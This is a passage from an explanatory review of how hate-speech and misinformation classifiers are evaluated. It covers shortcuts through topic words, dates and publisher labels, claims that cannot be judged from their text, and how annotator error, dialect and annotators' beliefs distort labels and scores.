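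Researchers apply these remedies inconsistently. Mu and colleagues proposed that two major conferences add a question about duplicates to the checklists authors fill in. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026), a study of mental-health detection, keeps each author's posts in either the training or the test data. It cites earlier work in which overlap added 5 to 10 points in authorship tasks, and notes that many studies still split post by post. Even Meisenbacher and colleagues, who study what classifiers learn about authors, tested their hate-speech classifier on a random sample of tweets by the same ten people whose tweets it was trained on, and it scored 0.91.

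## Tests of whether topic, keywords or date give the label away

A test can be misleading even without copies or shared authors if the two classes of posts came from different sources. Suppose a team combines 500 false claims from a fact-checking site's 2016 archive with 500 true posts downloaded in one week of 2014. The rule "everything from 2016 is false" gets every post right. A classifier that reads only the text can approximate this rule by learning the names of the 2016 election candidates. The rule is useless on a platform, because people post true and false things every day.

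Dates, search terms and publishers can all give a classifier a shortcut to the label. Search terms do this when they bring back mostly hateful posts on one subject and mostly harmless posts on another. Publishers do it when the true articles come from one set of outlets and the false ones from another. Researchers look for shortcuts with probes, which are classifiers that see only information that should be irrelevant to the label. If a probe scores well, that information gives the label away.

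### Topic words in hate-speech datasets

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, ran the same simple text classifier on six datasets. They used the datasets of Waseem and Hovy and of Founta and colleagues, a large set of Wikipedia comments, and one smaller set each from Razavi, Warner and Kumar and their colleagues. They merged all the finer labels into one class, "abusive", covering both hate speech and offensive language. They also counted how many abusive posts contain a word from a lexicon of abusive terms. Abuse without these words, such as sarcasm or a politely worded stereotype, should be harder to detect.

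| Dataset | Way of finding posts | Abusive posts that contain an abusive word | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | Random, plus extra comments by blocked users | 76.9% | 88.2 |
| Founta | Random, plus extra offensive tweets | 75.9% | 87.3 |
| Razavi | Random, plus extra abusive posts | 64.7% | 83.3 |
| Warner | By topic | 51.3% | 71.8 |
| Waseem and Hovy | By topic | 44.4% | 80.5 |
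| Kumar | By topic | 32.7% | 70.4 |

Waseem and Hovy's dataset breaks the pattern. More than half of its abusive tweets contain no abusive word, yet the classifier scored 80.5 on it. To find out why, Wiegand and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how strongly a word goes with a class:

- PMI(word, abusive) = log [P(abusive | word) / P(abusive)]

Here P(abusive) is the share of all posts that are abusive, and P(abusive | word) is the same share among posts that contain the word. A word that is equally common in abusive and non-abusive posts has a PMI of zero. In Founta and colleagues' data, the ten words with the highest PMI are all insults, slurs or obscenities. In Waseem and Hovy's data, the top four are "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer", and "sport" and "driver" are also in the top ten. The dataset contains many sexist tweets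 about women as football commentators and hardly any harmless tweets about football.

Wiegand and colleagues then trained a classifier on this dataset and ran it on 500 other tweets that mention "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% of them, but when the researchers read the tweets, they found at most 5% were abusive. So at most 25 of about 350 flags were right, a precision of about 7% at best, and the classifier wrongly flagged at least two thirds of the harmless tweets.

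They also deleted 25 topic words unrelated to abuse, about 0.2% of the vocabulary, and macro-F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7. Deleting the 17 search terms that Waseem and Hovy had used instead lowered it to 76.3, since even those terms help predict the label. In this dataset, tweets with "WomenAgainstFeminism" tend to be abusive, and tweets with "gamergate" tend not to be. These drops are a minimum, because the researchers picked the 25 words from only the top 100.

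The other two topic-based datasets have similar problems. In Warner's data, "CBS" and "Hollywood" are among the best predictors of abuse because of the antisemitic claim that Jews control the American media. Almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" in that data are in abusive posts. In Kumar's data, common Arabic names such as Azan and Nahid are associated with abuse. A moderation system trained on such data could hide posts because they mention the people it should protect.

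In datasets that start from a random sample, the best predictors are abusive words, and classifiers trained on one of these datasets still work fairly well on another. A weakness of these datasets is that most of their abuse is explicit and easy to find. Wiegand and colleagues could not tell whether explicit abuse is more common or whether annotators notice it more readily. The topics of harmless posts can also reveal the label. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) found that harmless comments in the Wikipedia data tend to be about topics specific to that platform, so a classifier can treat talk about Wikipedia as a sign of harmlessness, which won't help it on other platforms.

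Searching for offensive words causes a different imbalance, because it mostly finds posts that contain swearing rather than abuse. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) compares three datasets and finds that Davidson and colleagues' is the richest in keywords and has the smallest share of abuse relative to merely offensive posts.

Wiegand and colleagues compared datasets from different platforms, so some of the differences they attribute to sampling could come from the platforms. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, tried to separate the two effects. They drew samples of 20,000 posts, both at random and by topic word, from each of two very large comment collections, one from Wikipedia and one from the commenting platform Civil Comments. F1 on abusive posts was 65.6 for the random Wikipedia samples and 52.0 for the topic samples. On Civil Comments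 it was 33.7 and 28.9. Topic sampling lowered F1 in both collections, but the difference between collections was much larger than the difference between sampling methods.

That result is a reason not to blame sampling for everything, but it doesn't contradict the football test. Razo and Kübler searched for neutral words such as "immigration" and "muslim", which return harmless posts as well as abusive ones, so their samples may not contain shortcuts as strong as "football". When they narrowed the topic to the single word "Trump", F1 on abusive posts rose from 28.9 to 38.9. The share of abusive posts also rose, from 9.3% to 13.6%, which may explain part of the gain.

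If a few words give the label away, the dataset's makers can fix this by adding random tweets that contain those words. Most random tweets containing "football" are harmless, for example, so the word stops predicting abuse. Wiegand and colleagues recommend this but point out that Waseem and Hovy's data contains many more biased words than the four obvious ones.

### Forty common words in misinformation datasets

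Thibault, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, looked for the same kind of problem on a much larger scale. They collected 75 datasets with about 121 million items and closely examined 45 of them, 36 made up of one- or two-sentence claims and 9 of longer passages, mostly news articles. The final version appeared in August 2025 at KDD, a data-mining conference.

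The keyword probe is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, each a series of simple tests on the input. Its only input was the 40 most frequent words in the dataset, excluding words like "the" and "of". Nobody can tell from 40 common words whether a claim is true, so the forest should do no better than random guessing, which gets a macro-F1 of about 50.

Thibault and colleagues list probe scores for 26 claim datasets and 8 passage datasets, and flag six of each. One of the claim datasets, TruthSeeker, has about 180,000 tweets. Only 44 of its 10,664 tweets containing "Biden" are labelled true, so a classifier trained on it could learn to label almost any tweet about Joe Biden false. All 2,584 tweets containing "Harris" are labelled false. "Trump" is the exception among politicians, with 6,229 tweets labelled true and 3,651 labelled false. The words "pfizer",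 "vaccines" and "michigan" appear only in tweets labelled false, and "marijuana", "wealth" and "terrorism" only in tweets labelled true.

The cause is probably the way its makers collected the tweets. They took about 1,400 claims that PolitiFact had rated, searched Twitter for keywords from each claim, and asked crowdworkers to check the results. Each claim contributes about 130 tweets on average, which share its keywords and mostly share its label. A classifier that recognises the claim from one word can therefore usually predict the label without assessing whether the claim is true.

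In IFND, a dataset of Indian news items, 99.8% of the 9,384 items containing the word "fact" are false. The true items come from newspapers and the false ones from the columns of fact-checking sites, so the word probably comes from fact-checkers' own headlines. In MM-COVID, a multilingual dataset about the pandemic, all 134 items containing the word "clinic" are true.

### The date as a predictor

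The date test comes from Pelrine, Danovitch and Rabbany (2021), *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection*. While comparing language models with more elaborate misinformation detectors, they noticed that posting time separated the classes in Twitter15 and Twitter16 surprisingly well. Tweet IDs contain the time of posting. In the 18-digit IDs used from 2011 to 2018, the first three digits give the date to within about three days, and the first two to within about four weeks.

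Pelrine and colleagues trained a random forest on those digits alone. Twitter15 has four equally common classes (true, false, unverified and not a rumour), so random guessing gets a macro-F1 of 25. The forest scored 80.1 with three digits, compared with 77.5 for BERT, a language model that read the tweets themselves, and 91.0 for the best published system. With only two digits, it reached an F1 of 99.4 on the class "not a rumour". On Twitter16, the forest came close to the best published score of 92.4.

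The rumours in these datasets came from fact-checking sites, while the other tweets came from Twitter's public stream, and the two groups date from different periods. A text classifier doesn't see the ID number, but words also reveal the date. Twitter15 has 44 tweets that mention "Trump", and none of them has the label "true" or "false". In Twitter16, the word "Steve" is an almost certain sign of falsehood because one tweet about the adoption of Steve Jobs, with the label "false", appears there 17 times with small variations. (Jobs really was adopted, so the label is doubtful too.)

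Thibault and colleagues ran the date probe on the 19 datasets that include dates or tweet numbers, using only items labelled true or false. The table lists every dataset they marked as failing the keyword probe, the date probe or both. All figures are macro-F1, and a dash means they give no score.

| Dataset | Contents | 40 words | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFND | Indian news claims | 82.2 | – |
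| MM-COVID | Covid claims in six languages | 77.1 | – |
| TruthSeeker | Tweets matched to PolitiFact claims | 66.8 | – |
| Twitter16 | Rumour tweets | 66.4 | 95.9 |
| Twitter15 | Rumour tweets | 62.2 | 85.6 |
| CoAID | Covid health claims | 60.9 | 48.3 |
| Rumors | Claims from the fact-checking site Snopes | 45.6 | 74.2 |
| MediaEval | Tweets with images of news events | – | 72.2 |
| ClaimsKG | Claims from 13 fact-checking sites | 44.0 | 62.3 |
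| FibVID | Covid claims | 53.3 | 62.2 |
| X-Fact | Claims in 25 languages | 45.8 | 61.5 |
| BanFakeNews | Bangla news articles | 91.8 | 98.3 |
| ISOT | News articles | 91.8 | 87.7 |
| TI-CNN | News articles | 89.1 | 78.1 |
| BenjaminPoliticalNews | Political articles | 72.2 | – |
| Celebrity | Celebrity gossip | 64.0 | – |
| CT-FAN | Articles from fact-checking sites | 62.2 | – |

The three date scores near 62 are borderline. Thibault and colleagues mark them as failures in their overview but call them little better than chance in their discussion. Most of the 45 datasets include no dates, so many more could have the same problem undetected.

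Another test is to split the data by time. Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023), in *It's about Time*, trained BERT to separate rumours from other posts in four datasets, once with random splits and once with the oldest 70% for training and the newest 20% for testing. In Twitter16 and Weibo, the rumours and the other posts don't overlap in time, so a plain split by date could leave only one class in the test set. For those two datasets they sorted each class by date separately, and they did the same on the other two for comparison.

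| Dataset | Random split | Each class sorted by date | All posts sorted by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 87.9 | 52.8 | 52.9 |
| Twitter16 | 91.5 | 47.2 | – |
| PHEME | 84.8 | 75.7 | 73.7 |
| Weibo | 91.2 | 87.5 | – |

On Twitter16, BERT's accuracy on the newest posts was about 54%, barely better than chance. Near-copies explain part of the drop from its accuracy with random splits, where 14% to 30% of test posts closely resembled a training post, compared with 2% to 7% with splits by date. Accuracy fell only slightly on Weibo, but signs of the date may still help the classifier there, because sorting each class separately keeps the rumours and the other posts in different periods.

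PHEME's tweets cover nine news events, so a classifier can be tested on an event missing from its training data. When Mu and colleagues left out one event at a time, BERT scored 70.7, close to its score on the newest posts. Pelrine and colleagues used a harder task, sorting rumours into true, false and unverified. RoBERTa, a larger relative of BERT, scored 87.7 with a random split of the five largest events. It scored 29.0 when trained on four of those events and tested on the fifth, the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. The lower score comes from one run on one event, but it suggests that the model had learned which stories were true and little that would help it classify rumours about a new story.

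A later study, *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (2023), also splits the data backwards, training on the newest rumours and testing on the oldest. If performance drops in both directions, the cause can't simply be that newer rumours are harder.

Pelrine and colleagues suggest replacing the true tweets with others from the same days as the false ones. The date would then no longer predict the label, and no new false tweets, which are scarce, would be needed. Repeated stories, such as the one about Steve Jobs, would remain.

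### Labels that belong to the publisher

Checking thousands of news articles individually is expensive, so many datasets give each article the rating of the site that published it. This can mislabel accurate articles. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an accurate *Daily Mail* report that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. The BBC published a very similar story, but the *Daily Mail* version is labelled "unreliable" because the website Media Bias/Fact Check gives the *Daily Mail* a low factual rating.

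When articles are labelled by publisher, a classifier may learn to recognise publishers. Zhou and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the 2018 edition of NELA, a collection of news articles with publisher-level labels, and weighted both classes equally so that guessing gets 50%. With a random split, accuracy was 96.9%. When every test article came from a site that was not in the training data, accuracy averaged 80.4% over five splits and ranged from below 60% to above 90%. The model did best on new sites that resembled training sites with the same label, so it may do worst on new kinds of unreliable site.

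They also shuffled the labels among the sites at random. A site's label then had no relation to its reliability, so a model could only succeed by memorising which site had which label. RoBERTa still got 95.0% with a random split, only 1.9 points less than with the real labels.

Zhou and colleagues trained on NELA articles from 2018, tested on each month of 2019, and found no clear decline in performance as the time gap grew. Publishers keep their style from one year to the next, whereas rumours are about whatever is in the news. A date split can therefore expose a shortcut in one dataset and miss one in another.

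ISOT, the news dataset whose true articles all come from one agency, is an extreme case. Verma trained a classifier on only each article's subject field, and it scored an F1 of 1.000 because the two classes use entirely different subject names. The style of the articles also reveals the label. The word "Reuters" in brackets appears in 99.2% of the true articles and 0.04% of the false ones. After Verma removed it along with the duplicates, F1 was still 0.98. Removing the 1,000 most predictive words as well lowered it to 0.93.

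Verma then trained on some subjects and tested on others, and F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.81. Much of that fall came from the lower share of false articles in the new test set, 12% instead of 46%. With the shares made equal, F1 was 0.94. The simple classifier's average precision fell by 5.2 points. DistilBERT, a small language model, did slightly better than the simple classifier on the random split but lost 12.9 points of average precision on the new subjects. A more capable model can learn a shortcut more thoroughly, so switching to one doesn't solve the problem.

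*Yesterday's News* (2024) describes misinfo-general, a dataset that still uses publisher labels but is designed to hide the publisher. Its makers relabelled existing articles, removed repeated articles and sentences, and masked or deleted text that identifies the outlet. They report that the publisher is difficult to identify from an article alone.

### From a possible shortcut to an actual one

A successful probe shows that a classifier could have reached its score through a shortcut, but not that a particular classifier did. On ISOT, a probe that uses only the date scores 87.7, yet Verma's classifiers lost almost nothing on a split by date because they relied on house style. On Twitter16, a classifier that reads only the text can't use the date directly, so it may be able to use less of the shortcut than the probe's 95.9 suggests.

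To show that a classifier uses a shortcut, researchers have to test it where the shortcut fails. The 500 football tweets were such a test for the classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's data. For NELA, the shuffled labels show only that RoBERTa can memorise sites. Its lower score on unseen sites shows that much of its normal score depended on having seen the sites in training.

*UNMASK* (2026) partly automates such tests. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that shouldn't matter, such as a certain phrase. For each pattern, it writes a short rule that a computer can check exactly. Another language model then edits the texts, and the researchers use these edits to test whether the pattern drives the classifier's answer.

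*Truth over Tricks* (2025) tests misinformation detectors against shortcuts in sentiment, style, topic and perplexity, a measure of how predictable the wording is to a language model. Some scores fell by more than 60%, others hardly changed and a few rose, depending on the detector and the dataset.

A dataset can pass the keyword probe and still give its labels away through rarer words or style, since Thibault and colleagues' random forest uses only 40 words. FEVER, a set of claims that crowdworkers wrote by altering Wikipedia sentences, passed with a score of 41.3, but Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work that found unwanted regularities in fact-verification data. The probe is easy enough to run on every new dataset, though failing it is more informative than passing.

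### Claims that nobody can judge

Shortcuts matter most when the honest route to the answer is closed. Thibault and colleagues give the example "The senator said the earth is flat", which nobody can check without knowing which senator it means. They asked eight human experts (three of the authors and five colleagues) and one AI model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge how many such claims there are in 29 claim datasets. The humans judged 1,230 claims, about 42 per dataset, and the model 8,700. They sorted each claim into one of three groups:

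- **Feasible:** the text is enough. "Bill Clinton death ruled a homicide, death by poison" is false, since Clinton is alive.
- **Feasible with a web search:** something is missing that a search could supply. One claim mentions a Spanish law that permitted running during the state of alarm but doesn't identify the law.
- **Not feasible:** no search would settle it. One claim puts a rise in Covid cases down to more testing but gives no place or time.

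All nine annotators found that at least half of the claims can't be judged without a search. If a text-only classifier guesses on half of the claims, with true and false equally common, its expected accuracy is at most 50% + 25% = 75%, even if it gets every other claim right. A higher score would have to come from something else, such as a shortcut or a hint in the wording.

Even with a search, most of the claim datasets fell short of the researchers' standard that at least three quarters of the claims should be feasible. FEVER and HoVer, whose claims people wrote for fact-checking research, met it, but LIAR, the PolitiFact dataset, did not. Longer passages did better because they contain more context.

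The exact shares of feasible claims are uncertain, since two experts judging the same claim agreed 77% of the time. A majority vote wasn't the right way to settle disagreements, because a claim is ambiguous if even one person finds a second possible reading. Thibault and colleagues therefore averaged two figures, one counting ties as feasible and the other counting them as infeasible. Even when ties counted as feasible, many datasets had a lot of infeasible claims. The experts also saw only the text of each claim, so a dataset that includes the speaker and date would do better if researchers used them.

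Feasibility also helps explain why some datasets are harder than others. GPT-4o with web search tended to score higher on datasets with more feasible claims (a correlation of 0.56 across datasets). But feasibility hardly predicted whether the model would be right on a single claim, since the model can guess correctly on an infeasible claim and fail on a feasible one.

### GPT-4's scores and the limits of the labels

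Thibault and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 24 claim datasets, asking it to judge each claim from instructions alone. They ran it with and without a search tool, in which a cheaper model read web pages and passed on a short summary. Search improved macro-F1 on 14 datasets and lowered it on 10. The score rose from 81.4 to 90.6 on Snopes claims but fell from 50.7 to 44.8 on LIAR. One possible reason is that GPT-4 had already seen some of the claims and their verdicts during training. Thibault and colleagues say this could apply to a substantial part of the data.

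GPT-4 learned nothing from these datasets' training sets, including their shortcuts. On IFND it scored 56.5 with search, 26 points below the random forest that used only 40 words. On Twitter16 it scored 55.8 without search, 40 points below the classifier that used only the date. A leaderboard for these datasets would rank a date-only classifier above a language model that tries to assess the claim. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a stronger model would probably do better, but it would still be compared with systems that have learned which words and dates go with each label.

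The labels themselves are a further problem, because experts often accepted answers that disagreed with them. Two experts read GPT-4's explanations for 100 answers that disagreed with the labels in LIAR-New, a newer set of PolitiFact claims. They judged 55 of the answers not wrong, 30 wrong and 15 open to interpretation. On MM-COVID, both experts accepted 39 of the 70 answers that disagreed with the label, and both rejected only 3. On FEVER, where they checked the older GPT-3.5, they accepted 38 of 100 and rejected 34. Among 200 answers that matched the label, 100 each from LIAR-New and MM-COVID, the experts agreed that an answer was wrong in only one case.

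In one disagreement, over the FEVER claim "Vietnam is a place", the model responded that Vietnam is not just a place but a country. Other disagreements arise because the facts changed after the claim was rated. In September 2020 fact-checkers rated as false a claim that Lysol had tested its disinfectant against the new coronavirus. The company later did test a product, and GPT-4 labelled the claim true. PolitiFact had marked one statement in LIAR-New false because it accompanied a fake video, but the text doesn't mention the video and would be true on its own.

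Suppose a model agrees with 70% of the labels, and 55% of its disagreements are valid, as on LIAR-New. Then 16.5% of its answers are acceptable but count as errors. Two good models often differ by much less than that, so their ranking may depend on which one happens to share the labels' quirks. Thibault and colleagues conclude that agreement with the labels gives a reasonable lower bound on a strong model's performance but a very poor upper bound. They also argue that it's unfair to compare such a model with a trained classifier only by their agreement with the labels, because the classifier may have learned the quirks.

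This argument rests on small samples and difficult judgments. On LIAR-New, the two experts, who co-wrote the study, first agreed on only 60 of the 100 cases and settled the rest by discussion. On MM-COVID, a further 25 of the 70 answers satisfied only one of them. The examples are enough to show that the problem exists, but other judges could easily have arrived at a figure other than 55%.

As a possible replacement, Thibault and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate from 0 to 10 how much a model's explanation contradicts the professional fact-check of the same claim. With the best possible cut-off, this method agreed with the experts on 68% of the LIAR-New answers. That is weak, since calling every explanation acceptable would match the experts on 55 of the 85 disputed answers they had settled, or 65%. Thibault and colleagues don't recommend the method as the main measure.

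Thibault and colleagues advise researchers to read at least 25 random predictions that match the labels and 25 that don't, along with the claims themselves, before publishing a score. They say this would have exposed the impossible claims or misleading labels in most of the datasets they examined.

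## Experiments on how people label hateful and false posts

The experts who checked GPT-4's answers often agreed with the model rather than with the dataset's label. If labels are that open to dispute, a classifier's score depends partly on who labelled the posts and what they were asked to decide. Researchers study this by giving the same posts to several people, sometimes with different instructions, and comparing their labels.

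### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of posts to which two annotators gave the same label. It is misleading when one class is rare. Suppose two people each call 20 out of 1,000 posts hateful, but only five posts are in both groups. They disagree on 30 posts and agree on 970, so their agreement is 97%. Yet they agree on only five of the 35 posts that at least one of them called hateful.

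Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

- kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, and Pe is the agreement expected if both people assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. In the example, each person calls 2% of posts hateful, so Pe is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.961 and kappa is 0.23. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two people.

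Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works for any number of annotators and for graded scales, where it can treat ratings of 3 and 4 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 6. Krippendorff recommends an alpha of at least 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty is harmless.

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) note in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* that the crowdsourcing service behind Davidson and colleagues' 2017 dataset reported 92% agreement, although annotators were unanimous on fewer than a quarter of the tweets labeled "hate speech" by majority vote.

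Kappa depends on the share of posts that are hateful, so researchers can't directly compare kappas from datasets with different shares. Two annotators who are each right 99% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 98% of posts. Their kappa is 0.96 if half the posts are hateful, but 0.33 if 0.5% are. A low kappa on a random sample means that many of the "hateful" labels are wrong, but not necessarily that the annotators were careless.

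### What wrong labels do to a score

The platform from the first section has 1,000,000 posts, of which 5,000 are hateful. If an annotator mislabels 1% of posts at random, they will correctly label 4,950 of the hateful posts but also label 9,950 harmless posts hateful. About two thirds of the 14,900 posts labelled hateful would then be harmless.

Now score a perfect classifier against these labels. It flags the 5,000 hateful posts, and 4,950 of them carry the label "hateful", so its measured precision is 99%. Its measured recall is 4,950 out of 14,900, or 33%. Anyone reading that score would conclude that the classifier misses most hate, when it misses none. In general, where p is prevalence and e is the annotators' error rate:

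- measured recall of a perfect classifier = p(1 − e) / [p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e]

Taking the majority label of three annotators greatly reduces labelling errors if the annotators err independently. If each has a 1% error rate, at least two of them mislabel the same post about 0.03% of the time, which leaves some 300 harmless posts among the 5,300 labelled hateful. At a 5% error rate, however, more than half of the posts labelled hateful are still harmless.

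| Error rate per annotator | Source of label | Harmless share of posts labelled hateful | Perfect classifier's measured precision | Perfect classifier's measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | One annotator | 67% | 99% | 33% |
| 1% | Majority of three | 6% | Nearly 100% | 94% |
| 5% | One annotator | 91% | 95% | 9% |
| 5% | Majority of three | 59% | 99% | 41% |

Labelling errors distort measured recall less as hate becomes more common. If a single annotator mislabels 1% of posts, a perfect classifier's measured recall is 92% when a tenth of the posts are hateful and 99% when half are. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) reports the same pattern for medical diagnosis. An error-free model scored against imperfect labels had highly unstable measured recall at a disease prevalence of 10% and steadier recall at 30%. Labelling errors that barely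 affect measured recall in a dataset where hateful posts are common would therefore distort it much more in a random sample, where they are rarer.

The calculation for three annotators assumes independent errors, but annotators tend to misread the same posts, such as those containing sarcasm, unfamiliar slang or a quoted slur. If all three misread the same 1% of posts, voting corrects none of the errors, and two thirds of the posts labelled hateful are still harmless. Voting can even increase the error rate. If two out of three people in the pool would take a harmless phrase for an insult, a single annotator gets it wrong 67% of the time and a majority of three 74% of the time.

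Annotators also share a tendency to miss more positives when positives are rare, known as the "prevalence effect". *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) studied this effect in a field experiment. Annotators missed fewer positives when the feedback they received included more positives, and when they gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Adjusting the probabilities afterwards brought a further gain, which carried over to models trained on the labels. If annotators miss the same hateful posts, a good classifier would look worse than it is, because its correct flags on those posts would count as false positives.

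High agreement among annotators does not guarantee correct labels. Fortuna, Domínguez and colleagues (2022), in *Directions for NLP Practices Applied to Online Hate Speech Detection*, give the example of three annotators who all agree that cats are better than dogs, which shows only that the three share a preference.

### Short definitions and detailed rules

In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) tested whether giving annotators a definition of hate speech reduces disagreement. They used German tweets about the refugee crisis, collected through hashtags that can be used as insults. Two of the researchers first labelled each tweet, and their agreement was low (alpha = 0.38).

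They then showed 20 of the tweets to 56 internet users. A random 25 saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 relied on their own opinion. Everyone judged whether each tweet was hate speech and whether Twitter should ban it, and rated how offensive it was from 1 to 6. Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the questions and groups, far below Krippendorff's minimum, and the definition did not consistently raise it.

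Seeing Twitter's definition of hate speech changed some people's answers. Those who saw it wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% for those who did not. They almost always gave the same answer when asked whether a tweet was hate speech and whether it should be banned, so they seem to have adjusted their view of what Twitter should ban to fit its definition.

The two groups also ranked the tweets similarly. The share of people who called a given tweet hateful correlated at 0.90 between the groups. The average of 25 or more unreliable judgments can thus be quite stable, and Ross and colleagues suggest predicting a degree of hatefulness instead of a yes or no. Most datasets have only three to five judgments per post, too few for a stable average.

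Ross and colleagues tested a two-sentence definition. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) also tested detailed guidelines in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset as hateful or not.

| Question put to the group | Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
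|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does this meet the criteria for hate speech? | Definition and detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition again made no difference. The annotators who had it disagreed about as much as those who gave their personal view, and on the same tweets, so they were probably relying on their own opinions. The detailed guidelines raised kappa from 0.15 to 0.78. Annotators in each of the first two groups would have agreed on about 67% of the tweets by chance, so their raw agreement percentages make them look more consistent than they were.

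That experiment used only 200 tweets, found by keyword search, and its annotators chose between just two labels. Agreement under detailed rules is lower on harder material. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators applied the policy of the social network Bluesky, following written guidelines. They agreed on every post in the subset of safe posts, but initially disagreed on 31 posts in a random subset, 120 in the subset of posts close to ones that Bluesky had moderated, and 163 among the moderated posts themselves. Most of the disagreements concerned rudeness, intolerance and threats. Even with detailed rules, the annotators disagreed most on the posts where a moderator's decision matters most.

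In the largest labelling effort in hate speech research, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) asked trained native speakers to label 540,000 tweets under Twitter's written policy. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* reports that even these annotators agreed only moderately at the boundary between hate and other speech. They agreed most on the more extreme forms of hate.

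### Dialect

One of the best-studied patterns in these disagreements concerns African American English, a group of dialects common among, but not limited to, Black Americans. Several of its everyday words look obscene or insulting to people who don't speak it. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) used vocabulary to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in this dialect, in one dataset by Davidson and colleagues and another by Founta and colleagues. The estimate correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first dataset and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the second.

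Classifiers learned to associate African American English with offensiveness. One trained on Davidson and colleagues' data wrongly labelled 46% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, against 9% of those in the English more typical of white users. For the label "abusive" in the other dataset, the figures were 26% and 4.5%. The first classifier was still more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%). Most of the tweets in African American English were probably labelled offensive, so a classifier could score well by labelling nearly all of them offensive. Comparing accuracy alone would have suggested that the classifier favoured Black users.

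These error rates may be too low because they treat the dataset's labels as correct. If an annotator mistook a harmless phrase for an insult and the classifier repeated the mistake, it counted as a success. Sap and colleagues therefore also ran the classifiers on tweets from people who had stated their race in a survey. Tweets by African American authors were 1.5 times as likely to be classified as offensive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

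To test whether annotators were misreading the dialect, Sap and colleagues had people relabel 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with five annotators per tweet in each. One group saw only the tweet. A second was also told the tweet's likely dialect and reminded that dialect can indicate the author's race. A third had to consider the author's likely race. The table shows the answers for tweets in African American English.

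| What annotators received | "Yes, it could offend someone" | "Yes, it offends me" |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet alone | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The tweet and its likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The tweet and a prompt about the author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the changes are statistically significant except the effect of dialect on whether annotators themselves took offence. The tweets had the same wording in every condition, so roughly a quarter of the "yes" answers to the first question depended on what annotators knew about the author. About 75% of the annotators were white, and some may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment therefore shows that the labels depend on context, but not which condition produced the correct labels.

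The bias was much weaker for hate speech itself. The correlation between dialect and the hate label was −0.06 in one dataset and 0.14 in the other. A platform that removes only hate speech is less affected by this bias than one that also acts on offensive language, or one whose classifier was trained on data that merges the two classes.

### The annotators' own beliefs

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied how ratings of posts vary with who gives them. They had 641 Americans each rate the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, then fill in questionnaires about their beliefs. Five posts were vulgar but harmless, five were in African American English, and five expressed prejudice against Black people without slurs or swearing.

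For the prejudiced posts, beliefs mattered more than race. People who scored high on a standard scale of racist beliefs rated these posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57), as did conservatives (−0.44). People who thought hate speech does serious harm rated them as more racist (0.53). Black and white annotators both found the posts offensive, with average ratings of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5. So selecting annotators by race alone would change the labels less than selecting them by belief.

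Beliefs had much weaker effects on ratings of the other posts. People with traditional values found swearing somewhat more offensive (0.25). The correlation between racist beliefs and rating African American English as racist was only 0.09, and Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they rated those posts. This is surprising given the dialect experiment, but five hand-picked posts are a small basis for conclusions about a dialect.

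A second study resembled ordinary dataset construction, with 173 annotators, 571 posts and six ratings per post. The associations for prejudiced posts were in the same direction but statistically weaker. Conservatives rated African American English as more offensive and more racist. Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's sister company Jigsaw. On the prejudiced posts, the scores had a correlation of 0.29 with racism ratings from people high in racist beliefs and 0.17 with ratings from people low in racist beliefs. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance and both correlations are weak, so this is only slight evidence that the classifier reflects one group's view.

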